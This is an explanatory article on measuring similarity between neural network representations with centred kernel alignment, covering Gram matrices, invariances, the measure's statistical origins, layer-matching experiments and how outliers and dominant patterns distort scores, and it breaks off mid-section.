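# Comparing internal representations across neural networks with centred kernel alignment and Grassmann distance

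## Why activations from two networks cannot be compared directly

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Grassmann distance are two measures of how similar the internal representations of two neural networks are. A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of hidden units, or neurons, and each unit produces one number per input, called its activation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced CKA as a measure for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They wanted to know whether networks that start training from different random weights end up with similar representations, which layer of one architecture corresponds to which layer of another, and how much the training data matter. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare two brains, or a brain with a network.

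Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the relations among inputs in one network match those in the other. Grassmann distance, which combines the angles between two subspaces, measures how closely the networks' main patterns of variation coincide. To check whether the agreement is more than chance would produce, researchers shuffle which input in one network is paired with which input in the other, then measure again.

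Activations from two networks cannot be compared by subtracting one set from the other, because the two sets have no common axes.

### The representation matrix

The activations of one layer on n inputs can be recorded in a table with n rows and d columns, where d is the layer's width, or number of hidden units. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's response across all the inputs. This table is the layer's representation matrix, as defined by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

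In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) built such tables for 23 language models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using English words in short contexts as inputs. Every model received the same words, so the rows correspond across models, but the number of columns depends on the model.

The comparison requires each row to represent the same input in both networks. Studies that measure alignment typically present the same stimuli to both systems, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*. Matching rows takes care with language models, because two models may split the same text into different pieces (tokens). In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) kept only the token boundaries that both models shared and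 averaged the activations between those boundaries.

In a small example, Model A has two units, Model B has one, and both receive the same four inputs.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1 |

Subtraction fails at once, since a row of A has two numbers and a row of B has one.

### Why unit 7 has no counterpart

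Equal widths would not make the activations much easier to compare, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that, if the initial weights within each layer are independent draws from one distribution, training is equally likely to arrive at any reordering of a given solution. A unit's number therefore depends on the random starting weights, and unit 7 in one network has no special connection with unit 7 in another.

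If two networks differed only in the order of their units, one could search for the order that matches them. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Convergent Learning* with four image classifiers of the same design, trained from different random weights. The classifiers' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. The researchers paired units by the correlation between their activations, and in the first layer the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. One explanation they proposed is that a network might use six units for a family of patterns, such as faces, where another uses five, leaving one unit unmatched. They concluded that the networks shared low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual units that span them.

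Close matches are even rarer in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens of text to compare five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy, then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly rotating that copy's layers. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model and 4.16% of neurons in the small model.

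These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff, and nobody has a principled way to choose it. In the follow-up paper *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that, late in training, 11.33% of neurons in the small model passed at a cutoff of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6.

The matched minority seems important. Nandan and colleagues found that silencing the matched neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while silencing all the others changed them very little. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that the more cleanly a unit responds to a single concept, the more closely some unit in another system tracks it. This held across vision models, more weakly across language models, and between two macaque monkeys. But matched units make up a smaller share of all units as models grow. Dravid and colleagues found that, in models of up to 30 billion parameters,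 the number of mutual best matches grows in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times the neurons has about four times the matches. A comparison that relied on matched units would leave out most of the layer.

Two networks can differ in width even when they compute the same function. For example, copying a unit and splitting its outgoing weights between the two copies produces a wider network with identical outputs. The units of the two networks then can't be matched strictly one to one, but *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) addresses this by letting each unit partially match several others.

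### Centring and the Gram matrix

The alternative is to compare the inputs with one another inside each network, and only then compare the networks.

The usual first step is to centre the activations by subtracting each column's mean from every entry in that column. Without centring, a unit whose activation is 5 for every input would add 25 to every inner product in the calculation that follows, even though it does not distinguish between any of the inputs. Centring turns its column into zeros. In the four-input example, every column already averages zero, so centring changes nothing.

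The next step is to take the inner product of every pair of rows by multiplying the two rows unit by unit and adding the results. The inner product is positive when two inputs produce activations in similar directions, zero when the directions are perpendicular, and negative when they are opposed. These inner products form an n-by-n table called the Gram matrix. It equals XXᵀ, where X is the representation matrix and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

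Gram matrix of Model A:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Gram matrix of Model B:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **2** | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **4** | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both tables are four by four, whatever the widths of the layers, and each cell refers to the same pair of inputs in both. In both models, inputs 1 and 2 have opposite activations, and so do inputs 3 and 4. But the activations for inputs 1 and 3 are perpendicular in Model A and identical in Model B, so no later layer in Model B could distinguish those two inputs. This arrangement of the inputs relative to one another is called the relational structure of a representation. CKA is the cosine similarity between two centred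 Gram matrices.

### What a comparison may ignore

A measure is invariant to a change if making that change leaves the score where it was. Some invariance is necessary, or the arbitrary order of the units would affect the result. But each additional invariance also makes the measure blind to something. Following the classification of Klabunde and colleagues, these are the changes that matter most:

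| Change to the activations | What survives | What a measure can no longer detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering the units | Distances and angles between inputs | Which unit is which |
| Rotation or reflection | Distances and angles between inputs | What any single unit responds to |
| Uniform scaling | Angles, and ratios of distances | The overall size of the activations |
| Shifting all inputs by the same amount | Distances | The average activation |
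| Any invertible linear map | Which patterns a weighted sum of units can produce | Distances, angles and the relative strength of patterns |

Rotating Model A's activations by 45 degrees changes the four rows to (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each unit used to respond to two of the inputs and now responds to all four, but the Gram matrix has not changed. The same is true for any rotation matrix Q, because QQᵀ is the identity and so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. A comparison based on the Gram matrix therefore misses differences in how single neurons are tuned, which *Soft Matching Distance* criticises.

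It is reasonable to accept that loss because, in many language models, the function that the model computes does not fix the rotation. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, considers models that use RMSNorm, which rescales activations by their root-mean-square size. In these models, one can apply any rotation to the hidden activations and cancel it in the neighbouring weights. (With the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, only some rotations work.) Karasan applied such changes to five models and re-ran a procedure that estimates how many dimensions of a layer are meaningful, then uses them to judge whether a retrieved text contains the evidence for an answer. The median share of judgements that flipped was 26%, although the models behaved exactly as before. Changing only the procedure's random seed flipped none of 1,200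 judgements.

People disagree about whether a similarity measure should be invariant to invertible linear maps, which can stretch some directions more than others. If we multiply Model A's first unit by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the outputs stay the same, but the entries for inputs 1 and 2 in the Gram matrix go from 1 and −1 to 100 and −100. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports an experiment of this type on a small classifier of handwritten digits, in which the predictions stayed identical but the cosine similarities between inputs changed substantially. It seems natural to conclude that a measure should be invariant to these maps too, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) takes that position, based on which aspects of a representation can be identified in principle.

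Kornblith and colleagues argued against similarity measures that are unaffected by invertible linear maps. Their most practical objection is a theorem about wide layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and no input's activations are an exact weighted sum of the others', an invertible linear map can turn its activation matrix into any other matrix of the same size that meets the same condition. With 1,000 words as inputs and 4,000 units, such a measure would give a trained layer and a layer of random numbers the same score against any third network. Kornblith and colleagues also pointed out that gradient descent is sensitive to stretching, and that networks trained from different random starts have similar large components. If a pattern's strength recurs across training runs, a measure that ignores strength loses real information about the networks.

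The theorem seems decisive for whole layers with more units than inputs, but the right choice can depend on the part of the network. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the example of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates one token to another. Attention takes inner products between two sets of vectors, queries and keys. In ordinary dot-product attention, applying any invertible linear map to the queries and a compensating one to the keys leaves the output unchanged, so angles among the keys alone are not a property of the function the model computes.

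A measure that is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling can still depend on how a network implements its function. If we duplicate Model A's first unit and halve the outgoing weight of each copy, the outputs are unchanged, but the entries for inputs 1 and 2 in the Gram matrix double to 2 and −2 while those for inputs 3 and 4 stay the same. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) added, duplicated and rescaled units to obtain networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices. They also found conditions under which choosing the smallest possible weights removes this ambiguity. So a difference in relational structure is a real difference between two layers, but it does not by itself show that the networks compute different functions.

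### Sample space and activation space

The singular value decomposition separates the patterns that a layer's Gram matrix mixes together. It expresses the representation matrix as a sum of these patterns, strongest first. Each pattern has a left singular vector, whose n entries give each input's weight in the pattern; a singular value, which gives the pattern's strength; and a right singular vector, whose d entries give each unit's weight. The left singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the right singular vectors.

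Model A has two patterns, each of strength √2. One contrasts input 1 with input 2, in the direction (1, −1, 0, 0), and the other contrasts input 3 with input 4, in the direction (0, 0, 1, −1). Model B has a single pattern of strength 2, in the direction (1, −1, 1, −1).

The right singular vectors belong to activation space, which has one axis per unit. In activation space, Model A's inputs are four points in a plane and Model B's are points on a line, and the axes of the plane have no known correspondence to the axis of the line. The left singular vectors belong to sample space, which has one axis per input. Both models received the same four inputs, so they have the same four axes in sample space, whatever their widths. Hu and colleagues therefore compare language models through their left singular vectors. Yao and colleagues point out that any conclusion depends on the inputs used, since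 two networks may match on one set of inputs and differ on another.

The two toy models are closer in sample space than they appear from their Gram matrices. Model B's only direction, (1, −1, 1, −1), is the sum of Model A's two directions, so it lies in the plane they span. Model A also has a direction that Model B lacks, which separates input 1 from input 3.

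## Centred kernel alignment as a measure of relational structure

The Gram matrices of Model A and Model B agree on some pairs of inputs and differ on others. CKA measures their overall agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and is 0.71 for these two models.

### From Gram matrices to a score

Let X and Y be the representation matrices of two layers. Both have one row for each of the same n inputs, but their widths may differ. Computing CKA takes four steps:

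1. Compute the Gram matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
2. Centre each Gram matrix by subtracting from every cell the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding the mean of the whole table. Subtracting the column means from X and Y at the start gives the same result.
3. Multiply the two centred tables cell by cell and add up the products. This sum, written ⟨K, L⟩, is the inner product of the two tables.
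4. Divide by the norm of each table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared cells.

With K and L now standing for the centred tables, the formula is:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

This is ordinary cosine similarity, with each table treated as one long list of n² numbers.

The inner product from step 3, divided by (n − 1)², is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC depends on the size of the activations. For example, doubling every activation in X makes HSIC four times larger. Step 4 removes that dependence. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines HSIC without dividing by (n − 1)², which doesn't change CKA because the factor cancels.

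The two toy models need no centring. Their Gram matrices are identical in the eight cells that relate inputs within the pair 1 and 2 and within the pair 3 and 4. Each of these cells adds 1 to the inner product. The other eight cells add nothing because they are zero in Model A's matrix, so the inner product is 8. The norm of Model A's matrix is √8, or 2.83, and the norm of Model B's is √16, or 4. CKA is therefore 8 / (2.83 × 4) = 0.71. The score is below 1 because Model B relates inputs that are unrelated in Model A, and those eight cells increase Model B's norm without adding to the inner product.

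Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, prove that the score lies between 0 and 1. It can't exceed 1 because the inner product of two matrices is never larger than the product of their norms, and it can't be negative because the inner product of two Gram matrices is a sum of squares. A score of 1 means one centred Gram matrix is a multiple of the other.

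Without centring, the score can be misleading. If each toy model had an extra unit with an activation of 5 for every input, the uncentred score would rise from 0.71 to 0.9996. Cortes and colleagues used alignment to predict which kernels (functions that score the similarity of two inputs) would make accurate predictions on five data sets. With centring, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was at least 0.94 on every data set, but without it, the correlation on the gene-splicing data set was −0.45.

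### The same score from pairs of units

The inner product of the two Gram matrices can also be computed from the units, without comparing any pair of inputs. If X and Y are centred, then

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = ‖XᵀY‖²

The table XᵀY has one row per unit of the first network and one column per unit of the second. Each cell is the covariance between two units multiplied by n − 1, so the table is the cross-covariance matrix up to that factor. In the toy example, Model A's first unit has activations (1, −1, 0, 0) and Model B's only unit has (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying these input by input and adding the products gives 2. Model A's second unit also gives 2, and the squares sum to 4 + 4 = 8, as before. The norms are calculated the same way from XᵀX and YᵀY.

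This version of CKA adds up the squared covariances over every pair of units, one from each layer, so it doesn't require matching units between layers. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review*, point out that when each side has only one variable, the score is the square of the ordinary correlation. Two single-unit layers with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore have a CKA of 0.25. The score is zero only if every unit in one layer is uncorrelated with every unit in the other.

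Which route takes less computation depends on whether there are more inputs or more units. A Gram matrix for n inputs has n² cells, while the cross-covariance has one cell for each pair of units. With 1,000 words and two layers of 4,000 units, each Gram matrix has a million cells and the cross-covariance has 16 million, so the Gram route takes less computation. But in one experiment Kornblith and colleagues compared layers on 75,804 tokens of text. A Gram matrix for that many inputs has 5.7 billion cells, whereas the cross-covariance of two layers with 1,000 units each would have only a million. Centring the activations first takes little computation on either route, because the work grows with the number of inputs times the number of units, as noted in *SOTAlign* (2026), which presents a method for aligning vision and language models.

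### Strong patterns count for more

The patterns from the singular value decomposition show what a CKA score is made of. Write uᵢ for the i-th pattern of the first network, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ for the square of its singular value. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which is a weighted sum of one table per pattern:

K = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

Similarly, L = Σⱼ μⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ for the second network. The inner product of the tables uᵢuᵢᵀ and vⱼvⱼᵀ is (uᵢ · vⱼ)², the squared overlap of the two patterns. Substituting these sums into the definition gives the spectral form of linear CKA:

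CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Centred kernel alignment compares every pattern in one network with every pattern in the other, and weights each squared overlap by the product of the two patterns' eigenvalues. Model A's two patterns each have an eigenvalue of 2, and Model B's single pattern has an eigenvalue of 4. Each of Model A's patterns has a squared overlap of 0.5 with Model B's, so each adds 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4 to the numerator, for a total of 8.

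These weights strongly favour the dominant patterns, because each weight is the product of two eigenvalues, which are themselves squared singular values. Suppose two networks each have one pattern with a singular value of 10 and another with a singular value of 1. CKA is 0.9999 if they share only the strong pattern and 0.0001 if they share only the weak one. A high score therefore means that the dominant patterns agree, but the weak ones may differ in almost any way.

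Kornblith and colleagues examined how many patterns two image classifiers shared when trained from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The two Gram matrices acted similarly on the strongest patterns, but the number of shared patterns was much smaller than the number of dimensions in the layer. In the layer just before the output, it was about ten, the same as the number of classes. When the researchers computed CKA separately within each class, in a similar design of network, the values were close to those for all the photographs together, which suggests that the networks agreed on more than the class of each photograph.

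Other weights are possible. Replacing every nonzero eigenvalue with 1 gives the unweighted sum of the squared overlaps. This equals the sum of the squared canonical correlations, which depends on the subspaces the patterns span but not on the patterns' strength. Kornblith and colleagues left open whether another weighting would suit particular purposes better.

### Rotation, scaling and stretching

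Rotating or reflecting the activations by an orthogonal matrix Q leaves the Gram matrix K unchanged, because QQᵀ is the identity, so CKA does not change either. Multiplying all the activations by a constant c multiplies every entry of K by c². This factor appears once in the inner product and once in the norm of K, so it cancels and CKA stays the same.

A general linear map M changes the Gram matrix from XXᵀ to XMMᵀXᵀ, which can change CKA. For example, multiplying Model A's first unit by ten raises the inner product with Model B to 404 and the norm of Model A's table to 200.01, so CKA falls from 0.71 to 0.50.

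A more troubling result is that the stretched Model A and its original have a CKA of 0.71, which matches the score between the original and Model B to two decimal places. The stretched model can still produce the original outputs, but Model B has permanently lost the distinction between inputs 1 and 3. CKA therefore does not distinguish stretching a representation from losing information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) similarly proves that two networks can align exactly, in a sense that allows for scaled and duplicated units, without having a raw linear CKA of 1. Their CKA is 1 once the differences in scaling and duplication are removed.

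The reason for putting up with this is the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues about wide layers, which has a simple explanation in sample space. Any two representation matrices of the same size whose columns span the same subspace of sample space are related by an invertible linear map. A measure that ignores all such maps can therefore depend only on that subspace. But sample space has just n dimensions. Once a layer has n units with linearly independent activations, its columns span the whole space, so the measure cannot tell it from any other layer that meets this condition. (After centring, n − 1 such units are enough.)

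This is a practical problem because some convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, have layers with more units than there are images in the training set. A measure of this kind would need more examples than the network was trained on. CKA avoids the problem by keeping the eigenvalues, which can distinguish two layers that both span all of sample space but differ in which directions are strong.

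### Linear and radial-basis kernels

Everything so far has used the inner product to compare two inputs, which makes it linear CKA. Other kernels can take its place. The most common alternative is the radial-basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between two activation vectors x and y:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 when the two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Researchers often express σ as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, as Kornblith and colleagues did, so that scaling all the activations also scales the bandwidth and leaves the score unchanged. The table shows the kernel's value for three pairs of inputs at three bandwidths, with all distances in units of the median.

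| Distance between the two inputs | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

At the smallest bandwidth, a pair of inputs at the median distance and a pair twice as far apart both score almost zero. The Gram matrix records which inputs are close together and how close they are, but treats all other pairs as equally unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, therefore use RBF CKA with a small bandwidth as a measure of local structure. A bandwidth so small that every input is similar only to itself is not useful, because all networks then have the same Gram matrix and ordinary CKA is 1 for any pair of them.

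At the other extreme, when σ is large, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. The kernel is then approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖² / 2σ², and the squared distance expands into the squared lengths of x and y minus twice their inner product. Centring removes the constant and the squared lengths, leaving only the inner product. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) shows that the difference between RBF and linear CKA shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². How large σ must be for the two to agree closely depends on the data, particularly on the ratio of the largest distance to the median distance.

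The RBF kernel also has a computational drawback. It corresponds to an inner product in a space with infinitely many dimensions, so one can't use the shortcut through the cross-covariance and has to build the n-by-n tables. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default.

### Origins in statistics and machine learning

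On centred data, linear CKA is exactly equal to the RV coefficient, as Gröger and colleagues note. The statistician Yves Escoufier proposed the RV coefficient in the early 1970s as a way to correlate two tables of measurements on the same objects. The idea, as Josse and Holmes describe it, was that two sets of variables are related if the objects have similar relative positions in both. One of their examples is a set of 43 brain tumours, each with 356 measurements of gene activity and 76 of changes in the genome. Comparing these two sets of measurements is formally the same as comparing two layers with different widths on the same inputs. For decades before anyone applied CKA to neural networks, ecologists and food scientists used the RV coefficient, for instance to compare the taste of wines with their chemistry.

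The term "alignment" comes from the machine learning paper *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, 2001), which introduced kernel alignment to measure how well a kernel fits a learning task and so help choose between kernels. This measure was normalised but not centred. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed HSIC, which is centred but not normalised, to test whether two sets of variables are independent. With a sufficiently rich kernel, such as the RBF, the true HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent, whereas with a linear kernel a zero rules out only linear relationships. Cortes and colleagues combined centring with normalisation and argued that both were essential.

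These groups seem to have been largely unaware of one another's work. Josse and Holmes complain that kernel researchers overlooked the RV coefficient even though the two fields used very similar tests and corrections. They credit Elizabeth Purdom with making the connection in 2006, when she defined an RV coefficient for kernels.

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience closely related to centred kernel alignment, compares tables of the dissimilarities between stimuli. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Centered Kernel Distance* that the two methods use the same information if the dissimilarities are squared distances and the tables are centred. This is because centring a table of squared distances gives the centred Gram matrix multiplied by −2.

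### Matching layers across networks

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on pairs of networks that had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. Any similarity measure should arguably match corresponding layers in such networks, so that layer 4 of the first is most similar to layer 4 of the second.

They trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10. For each layer of each network, they found the most similar layer in every other network and counted how often it was the layer in the same position. They excluded the output layer, which left nine candidates, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

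| Measure | Corresponding layer found (%) |
| --- | --- |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3 |

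Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of units in each network that correlate as strongly as possible. SVCCA does the same after discarding weak patterns, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations. None of them found the right layer much more often than guessing would. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the normalisation, found the right layer 22.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA. Without normalisation, a layer with large activations can score highly against every layer it is compared with.

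The gap was far smaller when the researchers repeated the test with ten Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. The part of each model that processes the English has 12 sublayers, and one can take the activations at four points within each. Every measure did well. Linear CKA identified the corresponding sublayer between 73.6% and 95.6% of the time, depending on the point. CCA with squared correlations did so between 87.8% and 95.3% of the time and beat linear CKA at three of the four points. RBF CKA with σ = 0.4 was at least 89% accurate at all four. So the experiment gives strong evidence for CKA in convolutional networks, but it doesn't show that linear CKA is better than CCA in general. It also checks only which layer scores highest, so it gives little indication of whether a score of 0.6, for example, is high or low.

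Another of their experiments tested CKA against the accuracy of simple classifiers, each trained on the activations of one layer. They made networks deeper by repeating layers. Doubling the depth raised the networks' accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but at eight times the depth it fell to 91.3%. In the deepest network, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that these layers were doing almost nothing. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, as the CKA scores had suggested.

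Two years later, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, called CKA the state of the art. They also tested similarity more directly by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a single trained linear layer. Combined networks that performed well could still have quite different CKA values. The toy example gives a reason to expect this, since a linear layer can undo stretching that changes the CKA value.

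### Use in 2025 and 2026

CKA remains a standard way to compare networks. Lu and colleagues list it among the most widely used measures in their survey of large pretrained models, and Gröger and colleagues call it a dominant tool for comparing deep representations.

Researchers now apply CKA well beyond image classifiers. *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (2026) compares the layers of audio language models with electrical recordings of human brain activity. *MIRCID* (2026) uses both linear and RBF CKA to compare representations in a model of how drugs work. *MIPIC* (2026), which concerns text embeddings that still work when shortened, prefers CKA to CCA on the grounds that CCA is fragile and computationally demanding for very wide layers. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) applies linear CKA to recurrent networks, which process their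 inputs one step at a time.

Small samples push ordinary CKA scores upwards, and recent papers are more likely to correct for this. *MIRCID* uses a corrected estimator of HSIC, as does *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) in its main results on language models. Papers also commonly report CKA with other measures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), for example, gives ordinary and corrected CKA alongside SVCCA and several nearest-neighbour measures.

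Xiong and colleagues propose keeping HSIC but replacing the cosine with a distance. Their centred kernel distance is the norm of the difference between two centred Gram matrices, after dividing each by its number of units and adjusting for the number of inputs. Without those adjustments, the squared distance between Models A and B is 8 + 16 − 2 × 8 = 8, one for each cell where the tables differ. Unlike CKA, this is a true distance, so the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third, which helps when comparing many networks at once. Its square can also be estimated without bias from a limited sample of inputs and neurons, whereas Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. However, the distance depends on the overall size of the activations, which CKA ignores. Xiong and colleagues claim only that their measure is easier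 to estimate when data are scarce, as they usually are in brain recordings, not that it is better in general.

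## What distorts centred kernel alignment

CKA can be near 0 for two layers that carry the same information, and near 1 for two layers that differ in ways that affect a network's output. Most of these cases arise because one very strong pattern can determine the score. Others arise because the cosine is flat near its maximum, or because of the choice of inputs.

### Moving a few inputs far from the rest

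If we move input 1 in Model A from (1, 0) to (10, 0) and leave the other three inputs in place, the CKA between the original and the altered model is 0.55. As we move input 1 farther away in any direction, the CKA approaches 0.47.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general formula for this limit. Take a centred representation, leave a subset S of the inputs in place, and move all the other inputs a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the old and new representations approaches

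ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / v × √D

Here ρ is the share of inputs in S, m is the mean activation vector of S, and v is the average squared length of all the original activation vectors. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively has. D equals the number of patterns if they are all equally strong, and 1 if a single pattern has all the variance.

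The formula gives the same answer if S is the subset that moves. For the single outlier in Model A, ρ is 1/4, ‖m‖² and v are both 1, and D is 2, so the limit is 1/3 × √2 = 0.47. The limit is much lower for larger sets of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, 100 equally strong patterns and an outlier whose original activation vector had average length, it is about 0.001.

The score falls because the move creates a pattern that contrasts the moved inputs with the rest, and the eigenvalue of this pattern grows with c². When c is large enough, all other patterns in the altered layer are negligible, and CKA depends only on how strong the same contrast was in the original layer. The score therefore barely changes if the contrast already accounted for nearly all the variance in the original layer.

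The network's output stays the same if the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction in which the activations move, because that layer then computes exactly what it did before.

Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. Distances within each cube stayed the same and the cubes remained separate, but linear CKA between the original and shifted points quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA also fell sharply when the bandwidth was the median distance between points or half of it. At 0.2 times the median it did not change, because a kernel that narrow depends only on close neighbours. But in the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, that bandwidth was the least accurate of those tested for RBF CKA.

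They repeated the exercise on the last hidden layer of a convolutional network, using 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10. This time they moved the representations of one class's images in a direction that did not cross any boundary between classes, so one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. CKA dropped almost to 0. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, although it had to move much further.

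Davari and colleagues then trained networks to have particular CKA values. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to preserve its outputs while bringing the table of CKA values between its layers close to a target. Accuracy was 85.5% after they made all the layers similar to one another, and 85.4% after they made them dissimilar. They also produced networks whose tables formed pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, all with at least 85.3% accuracy. On corrupted images, which the training had not included, the networks with similar or dissimilar layers were within about half a percentage point of the original's accuracy. In one altered network, a group of images from a single class had moved far away from all the others. The training target did not specify this change, but it was an effective way to alter CKA.

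Ordinary training does not optimise for a target CKA value, and Davari and colleagues say that these problems may never arise in many applications. They worry more about comparing models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as publicly available pretrained models. They recommend using several measures and plotting the activations, since a plot can reveal a group of inputs whose activations are separated from the rest.

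### Outliers that two layers share

An outlier present in both layers can also raise CKA. Suppose Models A and B receive a fifth input, with an activation of (10, 0) in Model A and 10 in Model B. Their CKA rises from 0.71 to 0.98, although Model B still gives inputs 1 and 3 the same activation.

Shared outliers explain why a long run of layers in a large image classifier can appear to have learned nearly the same representation. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) compared the layers within each network. In very wide and very deep networks, many of the later layers had high CKA with one another and formed a visible block in the table of scores. CKA was estimated from small batches of inputs because these networks have too many activations to hold in memory for a whole dataset.

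In 2022, the same researchers traced the block to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics, as Davari and colleagues recount. The high scores therefore showed that the layers represented those few inputs similarly, but were much weaker evidence about the other inputs.

Davari and colleagues also showed that wide networks do not need the block to perform well. They further trained versions of ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, with two, four and five times the usual width until their CKA tables resembled that of the ordinary network and the block disappeared. Accuracy was 93.7% to 93.9% before this training and 93.2% to 94.1% after it. The CKA tables also kept their new pattern when the networks processed a very different set of images, microscope scans of lymph nodes.

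### Dominance of high-variance components

Even without outliers, CKA depends mainly on the strongest patterns. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how much CKA falls when random noise of equal variance replaces one principal component of a dataset. (The principal components of centred data are the patterns from its singular value decomposition, and their variances are proportional to their eigenvalues.) With many inputs, the noise hardly overlaps with the other components, and the CKA between the original and altered data is approximately

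CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

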